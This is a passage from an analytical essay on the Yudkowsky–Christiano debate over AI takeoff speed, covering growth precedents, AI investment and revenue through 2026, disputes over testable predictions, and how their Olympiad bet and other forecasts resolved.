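As a precedent, Kokotajlo pointed out that Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, but growth in world output picked up only around 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay objected that Europe's own output was already unusual by 1700, and Kokotajlo agreed that the example supported his argument less than he had thought. If the commenter is right, the early signs appeared only in regional output figures.

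Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, strengthened the argument by citing economists who study technologies with a very wide range of uses, such as the steam engine and the computer. Such technologies can lower output at first, because businesses have to reorganise before they benefit.

A year later, Kokotajlo reported that he had discussed the essay with Christiano, who still expected growth to come first. Christiano reasoned that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier products did, so companies could use each generation in the months or years before a much better one arrived. That is plausible for software, which can reach millions of customers on the day of its release, but less so for the factories, robots and mines central to his reply about regulation.

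### Earlier accelerations in world output

The two apparent exceptions to Christiano's four-to-one ratio, mentioned earlier, come from AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*:

- **10,000 to 4,000 BC:** Output doubled in 6,000 years, and there is no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The figures are sparse, but at the rate just before this period a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.
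- **4,000 to 3,000 BC:** Output doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled within 4,000.

The Industrial Revolution does not appear on the list, because growth had already been speeding up before it.

These exceptions show that a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would have precedents, and that at least one came with farming, a completely new way of producing things, which AI might also be. But they did not exceed his threshold by much. The second doubling was about six times as fast as the one before it, and the first was seven or eight times as fast as the estimated earlier rate. If a one-year doubling followed a six-year one, output would first grow by about 12% a year. If it followed a doubling of seven and a half years, growth would first average nearly 10%. Either rate would be at least three times the current one and would last for years, so even if these accelerations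 were repeated, the economy beforehand would be very different from the ordinary one Yudkowsky expected.

This comparison depends on limited data. There are so few estimates for prehistory that a much faster doubling could have happened between two of them without showing up.

### Spending and growth by late 2026

Investment in AI has since grown enormously. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it isn't comparable to the trillions a year that Christiano imagined.

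*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025 and were on course to spend 77% more in 2026. That is a very fast rise, but far short of the tenfold jump in one year that would have moved Christiano towards Yudkowsky's view. The total is also still less than 1% of world output. As Christiano expected, much of the spending depends on hopes of future profit, and The Next Web notes that it has left Alphabet and Meta with negative free cash flow.

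Revenue is much smaller, but it has been growing at close to the rate that separates a slow takeoff from a fast one. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. If it kept tripling each year, it would not pass $1 trillion, or about 1% of world output, until 2029. Christiano wrote in his reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* that a slow takeoff by his test was very likely if revenue from general AI reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI transformed the world. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, he thought the outcome would depend on how investors valued the technology.

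World output has stayed near its trend. According to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the International Monetary Fund put growth at 3.5% in 2025 and expected 3.1% in 2026. In 2020, Kokotajlo had heard people argue that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 should give nearly the same chance to growth of 8% by 2025. He rejected the inference, and growth in 2025 was less than half of 8%.

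The 3.1% may understate AI's contribution. The IMF expected oil prices to rise by nearly 41% in 2026 because of the Iran war, and said the AI boom was offsetting some of the damage. The boom is also concentrated in the United States and China, which account for more than three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment.

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November. Axios (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision to business investment in the AI build-out and consumer spending. But one quarter is weak evidence of a new trend, and the IMF expected growth of 2.3% for the full year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, found that output per hour rose 2.1% from a year earlier,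 a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

Those two figures are consistent if AI is raising output mainly because companies are building data centres. A new data centre counts towards output when it is built, whether or not the AI inside it ever makes anyone more productive. The IMF similarly considers AI investment a boost to demand so far and says it remains to be seen whether higher productivity will follow, as Hou (2026) reports in *IMF: Global growth lowered to 3.1% from last year*.

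Christiano's forecast about investment has been more accurate. He predicted that spending would rise rapidly in the hope of later profits, while Yudkowsky doubted that regulators would allow those profits. But Yudkowsky also told Shulman in 2021 that he could easily imagine massive use of AI chips in a world that stayed "economically sad", with AI earning money at the fringes. The spending is therefore evidence against his scepticism about investment, but much weaker evidence against his view of takeoff.

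Output has so far grown as Yudkowsky expected, but this is weak evidence against Christiano because a slow takeoff would look the same at this stage. In the example above, AI makes up nearly 1% of output in year 2, when total growth is still only 3.6%. The two forecasts differ clearly only once AI is several per cent of the economy, when only Christiano's requires growth to rise.

Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that there may not be time for investment and economic growth to come first. After OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, he wrote that recent progress made a fast takeoff, as defined by the growth test, look more and more likely, because he thought superintelligence was only a few years away. In his reply, Christiano had assumed a later date because he thought transformative AI would most likely arrive in the 2030s.

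The AI safety leaders whose median forecast for AGI was 2033 are in between. If economic output began a one-year doubling that year, a four-year doubling would have to begin by 2029, with growth averaging 19% a year. The IMF expects 3.4% growth in 2027. The economy could fail this test even if each AI system were only slightly better than the last, so failure would not show that AI had made a sudden leap.

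## The charge that the sudden-takeoff view avoided testable predictions

Ordinary economic growth up to 2026 and much of the other evidence fit both views of takeoff. Some of Yudkowsky's critics think he is partly responsible for this. They say he claimed that events had proved him right and surprised gradualists, but named very little that his view ruled out before the end of the world. They accuse him of taking credit for forecasts he never made and of holding a view that nobody can check before it is too late.

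### How the charge arose

At first, the complaint was that proponents of a fast takeoff had not answered the arguments against it. *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* (Gloor 2019) opened a discussion in April 2019, fourteen months after the essays by Christiano and AI Impacts, with a reader who could find no convincing reply longer than a comment from any established researcher. The longer this lasted, the less likely the reader thought it was that the proponents were right. This inference is fair but weak, because busy people leave both good and bad arguments unanswered, and MIRI's staff said they had been busy. The reader also pointed out that a rebuttal might motivate more people to work on MIRI's research, which would be more urgent if takeoff were fast.

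Yudkowsky finally replied in September 2021 that the people persuaded by Christiano's essay were the sort who had believed Hanson in 2008 and then got "caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2". Christiano objected that evening. In *Yudkowsky and Christiano*, he said that nobody can make such a claim without having made some kind of prediction beforehand, and that the predictions he could derive from Yudkowsky's views for 2015 to 2020 were "much more wrong than right". Christiano could accept that their disagreement might have no observable consequences before the end, but he said that in that case Yudkowsky shouldn't claim that his worldview had made great predictions or that the opposing one had made bad ones.

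Six days later, in *Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky*, Christiano was still trying to get a checkable statement from Yudkowsky. He asked whether Yudkowsky had a prediction in mind for how the quality of chess programs had changed over time, and whether neural networks would show up as a noticeable jump on a graph of it.

Christiano was right to dispute Yudkowsky's claim of vindication. Yudkowsky said on the first night that he had no strong predictions about how a graph of progress in Go would look. He also said that AI had gone further in his direction from 2015 to 2020 than he had expected, which he called "a case of me being wrong". Yudkowsky could fairly say that Hanson's forecasts had done worse, but Christiano had not made those forecasts.

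### What Yudkowsky ruled out

The charge that he ruled out nothing is too strong. As the previous section described, he all but ruled out trillions of dollars in AI investment, and he would have accepted 10% growth caused by AI as the start of what Christiano predicted. People could observe either event before any catastrophe, so he risked being shown wrong.

But Yudkowsky's view was compatible with most of the other outcomes Christiano asked about. Christiano suggested that, on that view, it ought to be surprising if AI were a big deal ten years later without any sign of AGI. Yudkowsky said it would be only mildly surprising. He could imagine self-driving cars, a much better version of Codex (OpenAI's programming assistant) and a hundred-billion-dollar AI companion industry.

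Yudkowsky's short-term expectations for Codex were just as broad. He said he would have no right to feel very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it improved rapidly within two and many programmers adopted it. Christiano expected its revenue to reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. He complained that Yudkowsky seemed to be saying "who knows, could be anything", and should therefore be surprised every time something boring happened.

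Yudkowsky asked what evidence for his view people could see before the end of the world. Christiano suggested that machine learning might run into obstacles on the way to human-level performance, or that there might be a jump in some area people cared about, though he noted that Yudkowsky had reasons not to expect many of those. The most important claim, about a core of generality, could not provide such evidence because Yudkowsky expected the world to end soon after anyone found the core. He said there would be "some tiny utility" in Christiano declaring him right six months before the end.

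Each year in which AI becomes more useful without a leap can therefore support the gradual view, but the best evidence for the sudden view would arrive too late to help anyone. This delay follows from the view itself, so it doesn't show bad faith. But it gave Yudkowsky few ways to earn credit early, and he needed to be careful about claiming it.

### How to keep score

A forecaster gains one bit of epistemic credit over another by giving the actual outcome twice the probability. Suppose a confident forecaster gives each of 20 events a 90% chance of being dull and a 10% chance of being surprising, while a cautious one gives 70% and 30%. The confident forecaster gains log₂(0.9/0.7), or 0.36 bits, for each dull event. The cautious one gains log₂(0.3/0.1), or 1.58 bits, for each surprise.

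| Surprises among the 20 events | Who is ahead | Lead in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Confident forecaster | 3.4 |
| 3 | Confident forecaster | 1.4 |
| 4 | Cautious forecaster | 0.5 |
| 6 | Cautious forecaster | 4.4 |

Suppose there were three surprises and the cautious forecaster mentions only those. They favor the cautious forecaster by 4.75 bits, making that forecaster look 27 times as credible as the confident one. Once the 17 dull events are included, the confident forecaster is ahead.

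AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 were three surprises. To judge which side they favor, one would need to know how many comparable projects produced nothing remarkable in those years, and what odds each side would have given, which nobody wrote down. Christiano made this point in Christiano and Yudkowsky, where he said that Yudkowsky could not gain much by citing isolated events to which Christiano gave a 10% chance. Yudkowsky would also have to show how he could give such events more than 10% without losing out on "the 90% of boring stuff".

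Yudkowsky accepted this logic. He agreed that people should judge jerky progress over a whole portfolio of events, and he conceded a point over EfficientZero. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, another transcript from the series, he had also counted GPT-3 as some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, because Amodei had made "something like an advance prediction about it". He thought Amodei's view was close to Christiano's, so he was treating GPT-3 as some evidence for a view much like the gradualists', even though he said it had caught them unprepared.

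### The case for the defence

A theory can make a definite prediction about an outcome without predicting what happens on the way there. One defender of a fast takeoff compared this to the conservation of energy, which helps physicists predict the total energy of the products when tritium decays. It doesn't give them tritium's half-life, which isn't considered a flaw in the law. Similarly, someone can believe that AGI will arrive suddenly without having a view on how much money earlier and quite different software will earn.

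The defender was replying to a gradualist who, in 2023, had tried to derive a revenue prediction from the sudden view. Before growth becomes explosive, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year if takeoff is gradual, and less if it is sudden. For the sudden case, the gradualist assumed that annual revenue at that point was equally likely to fall in any of the six tenfold ranges between $10 million and $10 trillion.

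When revenue reaches $1 billion, it has passed two of the six ranges. Reaching that level had a two-thirds chance under the sudden view and was practically certain under the gradual view, so the odds should shift towards the gradual view by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion the factor is 3. For OpenAI's revenue alone, which was running at more than $20 billion a year in 2025, it is about 2.2.

The defender protested that these six ranges were not his prediction. That is a fair objection to the exact numbers, but the gradualist had a good answer. Anyone who predicts a sudden takeoff also predicts that earlier systems won't transform the world first, so those systems' revenue must stop growing at some level. If someone who holds this view expects growth to stop between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, then revenue of $20 billion is no evidence against the view, and stating that range would make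 it testable.

Yudkowsky also complained, fairly, that Christiano's view was just as hard to pin down. On the first night he said that he didn't know "what sort of concrete predictions it makes at all". He thought the early events in Christiano's forecast could happen in many ways without the later ones following. When he asked about AI upending the world as early as 2025, Christiano said that this would violate important assumptions behind the forecast and that he wouldn't trust it much in that case. In November Yudkowsky complained that whenever he proposed a test, he was told that present conditions were too unlike those Christiano expected.

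Christiano's view does leave him these ways to explain away contrary evidence, and it matters a great deal how one decides whether a field is crowded. But he also said that a big AI application from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. For instance, he would have been truly surprised if the EfficientZero paper had turned out to be crucial for making robots work. When Yudkowsky asked him what machine translation and self-driving cars would be like in 2024, he immediately gave medians and odds.

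The last defence is that wide uncertainty is itself a position. Yudkowsky said that on his worldview the future is mostly "not all that predictable with a few rare exceptions". This could well be right, and in the table above the cautious forecaster wins easily when surprises are common. But that forecaster wins only because there are numbers to score. If the future is hard to predict, that is a reason to give wide ranges rather than none. Yudkowsky was able to give a probability when somebody found a suitable question, as he did for the Olympiad bet.

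### The argument about track records

In May 2022 the dispute widened from takeoff to Yudkowsky's forecasting in general. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) compared him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says nobody can predict when recessions come, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 said a real track record requires forecasts that are registered in advance, clear enough that people agree on what happened, stated with probabilities, and numerous enough to rule out luck.

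The exchange followed a sharp change in Metaculus forecasts after DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could do many different tasks. Yudkowsky had mocked people who update in "excruciatingly predictable directions", though he had no public forecasts on the site to compare with theirs. Kokotajlo objected that Yudkowsky had never literally claimed a great forecasting record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo thought Yudkowsky was being obnoxious but agreed that the forecasts should have changed earlier, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published.

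Yudkowsky answered that he had made a successful prediction. In April he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three more years, which implied that it would move closer again, and a month later it did. Eli Tyre, another commenter, replied that if the forecast hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question.

Another commenter thought most Metaculus users would have made the same prediction anyway, because the forecast was so volatile. The commenter later reported that the median date had moved from June 2036 to July 2043 in about two months, then back to March 2038. With swings that large, a hint that the date will move in either direction has a good chance of coming true within three years.

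Yudkowsky also claimed that he had done better than Hanson in their 2008 debate, and on this point the commenters largely agreed with him. Hanson had predicted that AI able to use Cyc, a database of hand-written common-sense facts, would come well before AI able to use ordinary human writing, and language models proved him wrong. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's overall view had held up better than Hanson's, but pointed out that they had debated whether a small group could quickly take over the world, and that AI projects now cost billions of dollars.

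One reader disputed that point, saying OpenAI had perhaps 30 employees when it released GPT-2 and 60 when it released GPT-3. Ten months later somebody counted 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4, and the reader accepted this as evidence against small teams. Fourteen years after the debate, they could still argue about who had won, which rather supports Jotto999's case for clear forecasts.

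Others thought Jotto999 was asking too much of forecasts. One defender guessed that a hundred predictions about narrow benchmarks would supply only 1% to 10% of the evidence for judging how well somebody reasons about AGI. Elizabeth van Nostrand, in remarks that Bensinger passed on and endorsed, said that precise forecasting suits only a small subset of problems, often not the most important ones. A person can correctly believe that a stock is overpriced without being able to say when it will fall. But she also thought that people who make vague predictions and take credit for whatever happens don't deserve it. This seems about right. If so, Yudkowsky can hold his view, but he can't cite AlphaGo as proof of his foresight.

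David Manheim, who reviewed the post later, agreed with its main point but thought it focused far too much on Yudkowsky. Few people in the community have a significant forecasting record, so most of Yudkowsky's opponents would also fail the four tests.

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, published in June 2022, Ben Garfinkel assessed Yudkowsky's track record from his older writing. He drew on his earlier reading of old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, which had given him the impression that the record was worse than he'd realised. He later acknowledged that the post didn't explain how he had found his examples, and that this affects how much anyone should conclude from them. One reader wondered what an unselected record would look like and asked for examples of Yudkowsky's successes. Another answered that Yudkowsky had led the movement to take AI risk seriously when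 almost nobody was talking about it. A list of failures chosen with hindsight has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's list of successes.

### How readers judged the 2021 debate

In Harth's small poll, readers of the first transcript moved towards Yudkowsky on average, but not all readers thought he had made his view clear. One found the exchange "incredibly confusing" and still couldn't describe Yudkowsky's model or how it differed from Christiano's. Another thought he was avoiding bets and making his theory unfalsifiable, which didn't seem like how somebody confident and correct would behave. That reader soon worried that they had put this too strongly.

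A more sympathetic reader concluded that people can nearly always fit a trend to a breakthrough afterwards, but rarely use the trend to forecast it and often get it wrong when they do. This counts against the gradualists. The reader's example was an AI trend that apparently stopped as soon as Amodei and a colleague reported it. Neither fitting a curve to AlphaGo afterwards nor claiming it as a victory afterwards is a prediction. Christiano had already told Yudkowsky that his own account of progress in board games was enough of a "retrodiction" that he shouldn't get much credit for it.

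### More recent statements

Yudkowsky and Soares have done little since then to make the sudden view easier to test. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, they still call a takeoff probable, but they don't name a level of revenue or a length of task that would count as evidence against their view if AI reached it without a leap. They also say their main conclusion doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, so the lack of a leap would do little to weaken that conclusion.

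Byrnes, who doesn't work at MIRI, has been more specific. His forecast would clearly be wrong if a language model built a company with $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He also sets a two-year limit for reaching superintelligence, but the two years start only when somebody builds a more brain-like AI that does something impressive. When he dropped the word "plateau" in 2026, he may have described his view of language models more accurately, but he also made it harder to prove wrong.

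## The bets and how they came out

In the autumn of 2021, Christiano tried repeatedly to get Yudkowsky to bet. He offered to bet on the economic value of language models, benchmark scores, wages, the size of industries, progress in robotics, and how other people would judge machine learning's progress in five years. Yudkowsky could choose any of these or propose something else, but they made only one bet.

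### Why bets were hard to find

The main obstacle to betting was that Yudkowsky could rarely collect if he won. Christiano expected AI to change the economy visibly years before superintelligence, so he could win a bet on those changes as soon as they happened. Yudkowsky would win only if the world ended before they happened, and then nobody could pay him.

A bet on whether world output would grow by 10% in some year before a catastrophe had this problem. In February 2022 Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky could win such a bet slightly early, once there was clearly no time left for several years of fast growth. For example, output might grow by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. But Christiano found these conditions arbitrary, and Yudkowsky would still be paid only just before the catastrophe.

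Yudkowsky had named several other events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling over some four-year period, and somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano was happy to bet on growth, but he didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, or anyone to spend $10 trillion on one model before people had faced the danger from misaligned AI. He suggested a milder bet, such as whether anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run, but they never agreed on terms.

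Yudkowsky thought that if spending on a particular AGI project passed $50 billion, an observer should start to suspect, weakly, that Christiano was right. He guessed that spending of $10 trillion would be evidence favouring Christiano by about 20 to 1. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft averaged about $100 billion each in capital spending in 2025, but that money also serves ordinary cloud customers, so it doesn't clearly count as spending on a particular AGI project.

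Yudkowsky and Christiano came closer to a bet on the income from Codex. Christiano forecast a small start followed by annual doubling, and Yudkowsky offered to bet on "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted to bet on whether income would exceed some figure, because big jumps in value would surprise him but failure would not. Yudkowsky then suggested that Christiano should win if income followed a smooth exponential, Yudkowsky if it was jumpier, and neither if it stagnated, but they found no way to measure jumpiness. They also noted that income might look smooth even if the technology improved in jumps, because programmers take time to adopt new tools and competition keeps prices down.

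Yudkowsky and Christiano also made short-term forecasts in much the same way, by extending trends and deferring to good forecasters. Skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky had not disagreed. Cotra asked him whether he would bet that scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, would rise faster than Christiano expected. Yudkowsky first wanted to know that Christiano wasn't using the same trend lines he would use.

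Yudkowsky preferred to bet on a portfolio of trends, some of which would probably break upwards. He wanted Christiano to offer him long odds on such breaks, because he thought someone who believed in smooth progress should consider them unlikely. Christiano would offer only about the market odds, since he had never claimed that jumps were rarer than markets assume. Buying shares in AI companies didn't separate the two views either, since Christiano had put about 90% of his wealth into AI investments and Yudkowsky believed that Soares had bought AI shares too.

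Yudkowsky also predicted that a system like GPT-6 would need at least one large design change. He offered to say whether possible changes were small or large if Christiano named some. He called several of Christiano's examples large, and Christiano pointed out that by this standard large changes were already happening more than once a year.

### The Olympiad bet

One idea from September did lead to a bet. Yudkowsky predicted that the time AI took to go from first managing a task to beating the best humans at it would keep shrinking, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano offered to estimate how long AI would take to go from the level of a typical high-school student to that of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and to let Yudkowsky bet against his estimate. They exchanged probabilities in November, and Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*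 (2022).

Olympiad contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems, and each solution earns up to seven points. According to Epoch AI (2025), roughly the top 8% receive gold medals. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, and five were needed in the others.

The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would reach the gold standard in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contestants' time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano gave about a 20% chance of bronze or silver, but neither of them would get any credit for that result.

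Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests. To prevent disputes about which problem was hardest, he set a rule in advance. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In either case, Problem 3 would count instead. He thought machines could solve many geometry and algebra problems by mechanical calculation, even ones that people find very hard.

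If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of epistemic credit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, or Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky without one. A commenter thought this was far too large a change for a question neither man had thought much about. Christiano mostly agreed and said it would be reasonable not to update much.

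If 16% was the right probability, Yudkowsky could expect to gain only 0.05 bits of evidence from the bet. At that rate, it would take nearly 70 independent bets of this kind for the evidence to favour him by ten to one.

Christiano was also uneasy because his opinion was the unusual one. He guessed that most people working in deep learning would give more than 16%. One commenter said 30%. Another set up a prediction market, which stood at 58% until a third reader bet it down to 40%. The bet could therefore show that Christiano was too sceptical without showing that Yudkowsky had seen something others had missed. On a logarithmic score, the commenter who said 30% would gain almost one bit more than Yudkowsky from a gold medal.

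Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal might lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He thought a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort and social factors, rather than the steady growth of machine learning models, would limit takeoff.

These numbers imply that he thought a gold medal was about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming. Given his overall 8%, that means roughly 13% with a hard takeoff and 6% without one. By the same reasoning, four contests without a gold medal should have lowered his 30% only to about 28%.

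### Gold without the hardest problem

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five of that year's six Olympiad problems. Google DeepMind announced the same result for its own model two days later. Both scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limits. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's answers.

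Yudkowsky won the bet. According to a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". Many others had also underestimated AI progress. In July 2021, one public forecast had a median date of 2043 for an AI gold medal. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's project, predicted in 2021 that AI would score only 30% on the much easier MATH problems by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

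Christiano's other forecast held. Nobody's AI solved the hardest problem in 2022 or 2023, and his rule gives the following results for the next two contests:

| Year | Problem 3 | Problem 6 | Hardest problem under the rule | Did AI solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Combinatorics | Algebra | Problem 3 | No |
| 2025 | Number theory | Combinatorics | Problem 6 | No |

The exception for algebra mattered in 2024. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes computer-checkable proofs, solved Problem 6, an algebra problem that almost no human contestants solved. Epoch AI describes its proof as a long, tedious case-by-case analysis, unlike any of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. Christiano meant his rule to allow for this pattern. Even without the exception, he could have objected that AlphaProof had several days instead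 of four and a half hours.

Christiano gained no credit from this forecast because Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it. If Yudkowsky had said 16% here too, Christiano would have gained about 0.19 bits, a fifth of what he lost on the gold medal forecast.

A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest came close to describing the 2025 result three years early. They argued that Christiano's two probabilities were too close together, since an AI could win gold without being close to solving the hardest problem. They said a specialised program might have scored 35 points on the 2015 paper and still had no chance on Problem 6, which was combinatorics. In 2025 a general language model, rather than a specialised program, scored exactly 35 and failed on Problem 6, which was again combinatorics.

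Christiano had said that he would update somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problem. This happened, so by his own account the result should have left his probability of a hard takeoff between 30% and 50%. He had already raised it to between 40% and 50% because of his reasoning about economic growth.

### How much the result showed

Christiano had described the bet as mostly a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it would reveal little about the nature of intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar theorem-proving methods. The bet couldn't test trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extend. Few people had invested in automatic theorem proving, and it had little economic value, so the result would also reveal little about crowded fields or about whether heavy investment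 would come before AGI.

The field had become more crowded by 2025, and the result partly supports each side. At OpenAI, a small team surprised many of the company's researchers by succeeding with an idea that few colleagues had believed in. This resembles the neglected idea in Yudkowsky's account of progress. But Google DeepMind got the same score the same week with a somewhat different method, and the startup Harmonic solved the same five problems with computer-checkable proofs. No project had the kind of lead that Yudkowsky expected from a secret, which fits Christiano's view better.

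Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the contest revealed little about AI's progress because of the problems the organisers happened to choose. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated the difficulty of the five problems that AI solved at 25 or less and the sixth at 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had at least five problems that easy, and only two other problems since then were as hard as the sixth. The contest therefore gave AI almost no chance to show ability between those two levels.

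Earlier systems had already solved some hard contest problems. In May 2025, Google announced that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available, solved the 25-rated Olympiad problem when testers counted the best of four attempts. Epoch AI considered reliability the real advance, since the new models had to produce five complete proofs with only one submission per problem.

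A medal is also a poor measure of ability because the threshold depends on how well the human contestants do. AlphaProof and a companion geometry system scored 28 points in 2024, one point short of gold. Christiano recognized this problem when he made the bet. He wrote that AI would probably get one fairly easy paper in four attempts, and that this possibility accounted for most of his 8% estimate. He was right about how AI might win, but he thought a win was less likely than most of the commenters did.

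The choice of problems affected the year AI won gold, but it doesn't explain away Christiano's mistake, because AI in mathematics soon went far beyond school contests. Shortly after the 2025 Olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not." Sixteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks in the proof-checking language Lean.

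### Other forecasts on record

Since formal bets were hard to arrange, Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano discuss what they expected in the next three years and have somebody check the transcript afterwards. Christiano gave numbers for several questions but warned that some were quick guesses and would be easy to beat. Yudkowsky mostly asked the questions, so there are few forecasts of his to compare with Christiano's.

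**Self-driving cars.** Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that Tesla would have full self-driving in 2024. If it did, he gave a two-in-three chance that its rival Waymo would also be operating in many cities. If it didn't, he gave a 10% chance that Waymo would be in about half of the big US cities. These answers imply the following probabilities:

| Situation in 2024 | Christiano's probability |
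|---|---|
| Tesla has full self-driving and Waymo is in many cities | 22% |
| Tesla has full self-driving and Waymo is not in many cities | 11% |
| Only Waymo succeeds, in about half of big US cities | 7% |
| Neither | 60% |

The last outcome occurred. At the end of 2024, Tesla's system still needed a driver to supervise it, and Waymo carried passengers in only a handful of cities.

**Machine translation.** Yudkowsky asked whether, in 2024, he could hire an artist who spoke no English and converse with them almost seamlessly through a machine. Christiano's median forecast was that real-time translation would be about as good as a fairly skilled bilingual person typing as fast as possible. He thought spoken translation would probably exist too, with longer delays, but that standard video-calling software wouldn't include it.

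This prediction was close. OpenAI demonstrated live spoken translation in May 2024, and Google began adding it to its video calls a year later. Christiano also correctly guessed that the method would be "boring", a big language model with some extra training. His price estimate of about one cent a word was too high. At OpenAI's mid-2024 rates, a translated word from its best general model cost about two thousandths of a cent. He also expected Google to have a fairly large lead, but by then several companies' general models were translating well.

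**Coding assistants.** Christiano's forecast for Codex was far too low if it is applied to coding assistants in general. He expected Codex to start below $10 million a year. AI Futures Project reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release. Revenue of $10 million a year in early 2022, doubling annually, would have reached only $160 million by then and would not have passed $2.5 billion until 2030.

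Yudkowsky would have won his bet on "anything else", though his view had allowed for almost any outcome. The result is less damaging to Christiano's general view. He expected a product's value to be roughly in proportion to the investment behind it, and Anthropic raised $30 billion the same month. A product that earns $2.5 billion a year for a company of that size is well within the range he considered normal.

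**Nvidia.** Christiano's forecast about Nvidia went worse. He believed the company was selling its AI chips at a tenfold markup and expected competition to reduce that markup. He also predicted that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies that benefit from AI, and suggested the chipmaker TSMC for comparison. He had lost a similar bet the year before, when his semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia's rose 70%. Yudkowsky made no prediction of his own but said people should be impressed if Christiano beat the market.

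Christiano expected Nvidia's markup to fall, but the company's overall markup rose. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, went from about 65% in the financial year ending in January 2022 to 75% three years later, which means it went from charging about 2.9 times its direct costs to charging 4 times. These figures cover all of Nvidia's products, not just AI chips. Nvidia's market value rose about ninefold between September 2021 and October 2025, while TSMC's rose about two and a half times. Christiano gave no date by which the markup had to fall, so he could still turn out to be right.

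This mistake bears more directly on takeoff than the others. Yudkowsky had asked how Nvidia could keep such a lead, which he called a "pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs". Christiano answered that the lead had lasted because the market was small and competitors had little to gain. The market then became enormous, but Nvidia kept its lead for years. A lead in selling chips is very different from a lead that lets one project take over the world, but Nvidia's lead is evidence that an advantage can last longer than Christiano assumed when a lot of money is at stake.

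**Shrinking intervals.** Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would pass through the human range faster and faster has held up well in mathematics. Chess programs took decades to get from strong amateur to world champion level, and Go programs took about four years, starting in 2012. In mathematics, OpenAI's models went from scoring 12% on a qualifying contest for the US Olympiad to a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 15 months. But Christiano had also expected most such transitions to take years rather than decades, and Yudkowsky had worried that Christiano would look up the trend and predict the same thing.
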